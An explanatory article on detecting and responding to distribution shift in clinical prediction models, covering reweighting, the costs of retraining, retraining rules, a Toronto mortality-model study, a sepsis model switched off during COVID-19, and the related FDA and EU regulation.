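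Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. In the earlier example of a clinic where 20 percent of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a cough has a 69 percent chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share with pneumonia to 50 percent, the odds across the clinic rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. Multiplying a coughing patient's odds by 4 takes them from 2.25 to 9, which gives the correct new probability of 90 percent. But if the share rose only because the clinic began inviting people with coughs, 69 percent is still right, and the same correction would make the model worse. The clinic has to know which change occurred, or collect enough labels to fit the correction directly.

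### Reusing old labels

When the shift is a covariate shift, a developer can retrain on the old labelled data, giving each example an importance weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the same ratio used to estimate the error rate. The new model, *g*, minimizes the weighted loss, Σ w(x) · ℓ(g(x), y), so examples of patients who have become more common count more.

The weights also make the results noisier, because a few examples now count for a lot. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size,

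(Σw)² / Σw².

If group A grows from 10 to 40 percent of the inputs, its 1,000 examples in a source set of 10,000 each get a weight of 4, and the other 9,000 each get a weight of 0.67. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 20,000, so the effective sample size is 5,000, half the original.

Larger changes reduce the effective sample size much more. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 examples are dialysis patients, each with a weight of 200, and the effective sample size is about 246. Weighting cannot help with patients missing from the source data, such as those over 90, so the hospital needs new labels for them.

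Reweighting also helps only if fitting the old model traded accuracy in one group for accuracy in another. This can happen with a simple model, such as a straight line that can't fit both groups well. A flexible model may already predict each group about as well as the inputs allow, and then the weights mostly add noise.

Other methods adapt a model using unlabelled records from the new period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compared such a method with ordinary retraining for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. A model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 did worse on those from 2017 to 2019, missing about one more case of sepsis and raising seven more false alarms per 100 patients. A model adapted using data from 2008 to 2016 and 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017 to 2019 missed about as many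 cases as one trained in the ordinary way on the 2008 to 2016 data alone.

### Working out whether a change pays

Suppose that group A's growth has raised the error rate from 5 to 11 percent, and that the hospital uses the model for 1,000 cases a week. The model then makes 60 extra errors a week. If each costs $500, the shift costs $30,000 a week, and a $200,000 retraining that removed all the extra errors would pay for itself in just under seven weeks.

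The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the new model removes only half of the extra errors, the hospital needs more than 13 weeks to recover the cost. If an epidemic caused the shift and the old mix of patients returns after five weeks, the hospital never recovers it. The extra errors also continue while labels are being collected.

These calculations treat the rise in error as known, but after an alarm from a label-free test it is only a possibility. In the earlier example where one shift in five was harmful, an alarm from the best test raised the probability of harm to 36 percent. A hospital that retrained after every such alarm would waste $200,000 in 64 percent of cases, or $128,000 per alarm on average.

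Labelling 200 random cases first, at $50 each, would cost $10,000. The hospital could then retrain only if it found at least 16 errors, which would happen less than 5 percent of the time if the error rate were still 5 percent, and about 93 percent of the time if it had risen to 11 percent. Waiting two weeks for the outcomes would cost $60,000 if the shift were harmful, or about $22,000 on average. Checking first is much cheaper than retraining at once.

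Withdrawing the model helps only if the alternative errs on fewer than 11 percent of cases, assuming all errors are equally harmful. If doctors take over and err on 9 percent, errors fall from 110 to 90 a week.

Restricting the model can be better than either keeping or withdrawing it. The model errs on 23 percent of group A and 3 percent of group B. Suppose doctors err on 9 percent of each group. If they take over the 400 weekly cases in A and the model still handles the 600 in B, there are 36 + 18 = 54 errors a week, close to the 50 before the shift. But the doctors need time for 400 more cases a week, and they may also find group A harder. If they err on 25 percent of it, the patients in A are better off with the model.

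### Rules for when to retrain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn this kind of calculation into a general rule. Over a series of periods, such as weeks, they minimize

α · (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. In the hospital example, α is 200,000/(500 × 1,000), or 0.4. If retraining keeps the weekly error rate 0.06 lower, it pays for itself when 0.06 times the number of weeks exceeds 0.4, which again takes just under seven weeks.

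They also give an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule over T periods,

T − √(α/L),

where L is the most that one further period's training data can change the error rate. If the limit is below 1, they advise against retraining. Suppose another week's data changes the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The square root is then √(0.4/0.001), or 20, so a hospital that plans to replace the model within 20 weeks should leave it alone. The formula can fail when retraining is cheap. With one period left and α equal to a quarter of L, it gives a limit of 0.5 and so rules out a retraining that could save four times its cost.

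Future error rates are unknown, so the method forecasts them with a simple regression fitted to the error rates of past models. The regression's inputs are when each model was trained, when it was used and how much the data had changed. The method then estimates the total cost with and without retraining, and retrains the model if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

Regol and colleagues compared their method with several shift detectors and with CARA, a cost-aware algorithm that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) introduced in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. The method from Regol and colleagues had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, a dataset on flight delays. The table shows average results on electricity price data. The shift detector, ADWIN, looks for changes in the distribution of labels.

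| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector takes no account of the cost of retraining, so it retrained about once regardless. This was too often when retraining was expensive and too seldom when it was cheap. A stricter significance level would reduce the number of retrainings, but the user cannot know in advance which level suits a given cost.

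The forecasts need a history of data and models. The main experiments used seven earlier periods of labelled data, with a model trained on each. A hospital that has just adopted its first model has no such history, so it would have to rely on a simple calculation like the one above.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, base the decision on statistical evidence of a shift and leave out costs. They use conformal test martingales, which represent the wealth of an imaginary gambler, as in WATCH. They split the training data into three parts, train a model on each pair of parts, and run a separate martingale for each model. The main rule is to retrain when two of the three martingales reach 100 times their starting value. On unshifted data, each martingale has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching that level, so the chance that two of them do is at most 1.5 percent.

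A martingale usually shrinks during a long period without a shift and then takes a long time to recover. Vovk and colleagues therefore add a change-point test, which they use in two schedules:

- In the fixed schedule, the user sets the date of the next retraining in advance and brings it forward only on strong evidence of a shift. The chance of doing so without a shift is at most 3 percent.
- In the variable schedule, the user sets no date and retrains whenever the test raises an alarm. The user chooses how long a model should last on average if nothing changes.

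The variable schedule makes planning difficult. In simulations with no shift and a target of one million cases, alarms came after 1.1 million cases on average, but a quarter came within 320,000.

Vovk and colleagues tried the tests on models that predict wine quality, trained on white wines and then applied to red ones. The tests based on prediction errors typically needed at least 50 red wines to raise an alarm. A test based only on each wine's distance from the training data needed fewer than 30, but it would also raise an alarm for a covariate shift that the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues point out that such a shift requires no retraining, and that tests based on prediction errors would not detect it.

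They also suggest, but did not test, a way to choose the data for retraining. The user would start with the most recent cases and work backwards until a martingale detects a change, then train only on the cases more recent than that point.

### Updating a model in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues simulated the whole process, from detection to updating, on records from the seven Toronto hospitals (five academic and two community) from January 2010 to August 2020. The mortality model was a recurrent neural network that made a new prediction for each inpatient every 24 hours. They trained and validated it on data up to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

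To choose a shift detector, they added artificial noise to the records and swapped features between patients. The best detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's output probabilities. They then used it on real differences between patients:

- It detected shifts when the researchers compared age groups, with larger changes for younger patients, and when they compared patients by whether they came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals. It found no significant shift between men and women.
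- At one hospital, it detected shifts in 2015 and 2018, when the numbers of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, changed.
- It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks.
- It found no overall shift for the pandemic, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Some of these shifts harmed the model's performance for particular groups of patients. After the change in BNP testing, its AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases and by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases.

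The troponin result needs caution because a detector that uses only the model's outputs can't rule out that a test result now means something different for patients. Finlayson and colleagues use the same kind of upgrade as an example of a change that requires updating models, because the newer test can be positive for reasons other than a heart attack.

Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at the academic ones. A hospital that retrains a shared model for its own patients may therefore make it worse for patients elsewhere.

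In the updating experiment, the researchers simulated daily checks from March 2019 to August 2020. The best settings they found were a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test on 1,000 hospital stays, an updating interval of 120 days, and training data from the previous 60 days. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training on all recent patients worked better than training on only selected ones. Training for too long made the model forget what it had learned from older data.

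The paper reports that updating the model during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe because the AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the paper gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups in its test data, which include the first months of the pandemic. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint, so the experiment supports updating after a shift but doesn't establish how much it helps. The paper also describes no separate period for tuning the settings. If the researchers chose the settings on the same months in which they measured the benefit, a hospital should expect a smaller benefit on new patients.

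### A sepsis model in the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis-warning model developed by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, write that the model was raising spurious alerts because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients. They add that this change "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". A fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection might now come from COVID-19. If the model's inputs did not distinguish the two causes, this was concept shift as well as covariate shift, and reweighting the old records would not have corrected it.

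Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

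Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14 percent. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the additional alerts were wrong. They point out that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

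The hospital acted three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported too many alerts. Its decision was reasonable even without an error rate, because the alerts were taking up nurses' time and the usual response to them may have been wrong for many patients. But Davis and colleagues consider users' complaints a last resort for finding faults, since patients may come to harm before anyone notices and staff may lose trust in the model. Counting daily alerts requires no labels and would have shown the change as it developed.

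### Who loses when a hospital withdraws a model

Ginsberg and colleagues warn that withdrawing a model can also be unfair. In their example, the test clears a model trained at hospital A for use at hospitals B and C but not at D. The test is most likely to reject a model for groups missing from the model's training data. These groups could lose out twice, first when developers fail to collect their data and again when the hospital withholds the model.

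Whether withdrawing the model harms patients depends on what would replace it, so a committee should compare the two for the patients concerned. Suppose the model errs on 8 percent of patients at site A and 15 percent at site D. If doctors at D err on 20 percent without the model, withdrawing it there adds five errors per 100 patients. If they err on 10 percent, keeping it adds five. A committee that only compared the model's error rates at D and A would make the same decision in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

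That comparison requires labels from D. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before using it in a new setting, and a hospital can also run a model silently after withdrawing it. If D admits ten patients a day from the affected group, it would have 400 predictions after 40 days and labels for all of them two weeks later. The labels would also help developers retrain the model for these patients. Ginsberg and colleagues write that a test like theirs should not become an excuse to avoid collecting richer and more diverse data.

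### Regulatory duties

A hospital may not be free to retrain a model at will, because a regulator may have authorized the model as a medical device. Subasri and colleagues noted in 2025 that the rules did not clearly define which parts of a continually updated clinical model may change after authorization. A hospital should therefore settle that question with the manufacturer before adopting automatic updates like those in the Toronto simulation.

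US policy was still developing in late 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after sale. The agency received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The discussion paper creates no new duties and does not concern classifiers like the mortality model. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made AI one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so more guidance may follow.

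Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a device after sale. It adds that an outside auditor might find shift detection harder, because the work requires technical knowledge of the product. The manufacturer usually has the source data and can retrain the model, but the hospital has the new patients' records and learns their outcomes, so their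 contract should specify who supplies labels after an alarm and who can switch the model off.
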